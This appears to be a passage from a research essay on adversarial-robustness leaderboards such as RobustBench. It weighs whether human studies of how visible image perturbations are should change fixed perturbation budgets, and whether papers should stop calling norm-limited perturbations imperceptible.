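Whether noise from attacks on different models looks similar enough to share one curve is an open question, but a fairly easy one to test. Researchers could attack the same photographs on several ordinary and robust models at one budget, mix the results, and compare how often people detect each model's images. One curve is enough if the rates differ by less than a margin set in advance, but robust models need their own if they produce more visible noise. Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw images from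 either a ResNet50 or a DenseNet121, so comparing those two groups would be a start.

Leaderboard maintainers should repeat the human study when they add a dataset, change the attack or show the images at a different size. When a new kind of defence appears, they should repeat it with at least a small sample. They should also repeat it when an attack starts to optimise for low visibility, because its perturbations may be much harder to see than others of the same size.

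### The case for leaving leaderboards alone

A fixed budget makes results comparable over time. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and the best now has 73.71%. This gain is easy to interpret because developers had the same target throughout. With four budgets to choose from, each developer could advertise the one at which their model ranks first.

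Human data would also depend on debatable choices, such as the display size and the highest detection rate that still counts as invisible. A second group of observers might give noticeably different answers, whereas rerunning AutoAttack on suitable hardware gives nearly the same number.

These are good reasons to keep ranking models at 8/255, but not to withhold the other results. RobustBench already lists other information alongside each model's AutoAttack score, including its architecture and whether its developers used extra training data. It could add an accuracy curve. Comparisons with older models would still be possible, because RobustBench stores many of them for download and the organisers could test those at new budgets.

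The quickest improvement is for researchers to keep the same budget but change what they claim about it, which requires no new experiments. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses 8/255 on CIFAR images and remarks that a norm limit often makes the perturbation imperceptible to humans. Removing that remark would not change the paper's definition of robust accuracy.

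Croce and colleagues could likewise drop their remark that common corruptions, unlike ℓp perturbations, are perceptible. They give a better distinction in the same sentence, that no attacker chooses the corruption to make the model fail. This is true at any perturbation budget, whether or not people can see the change.
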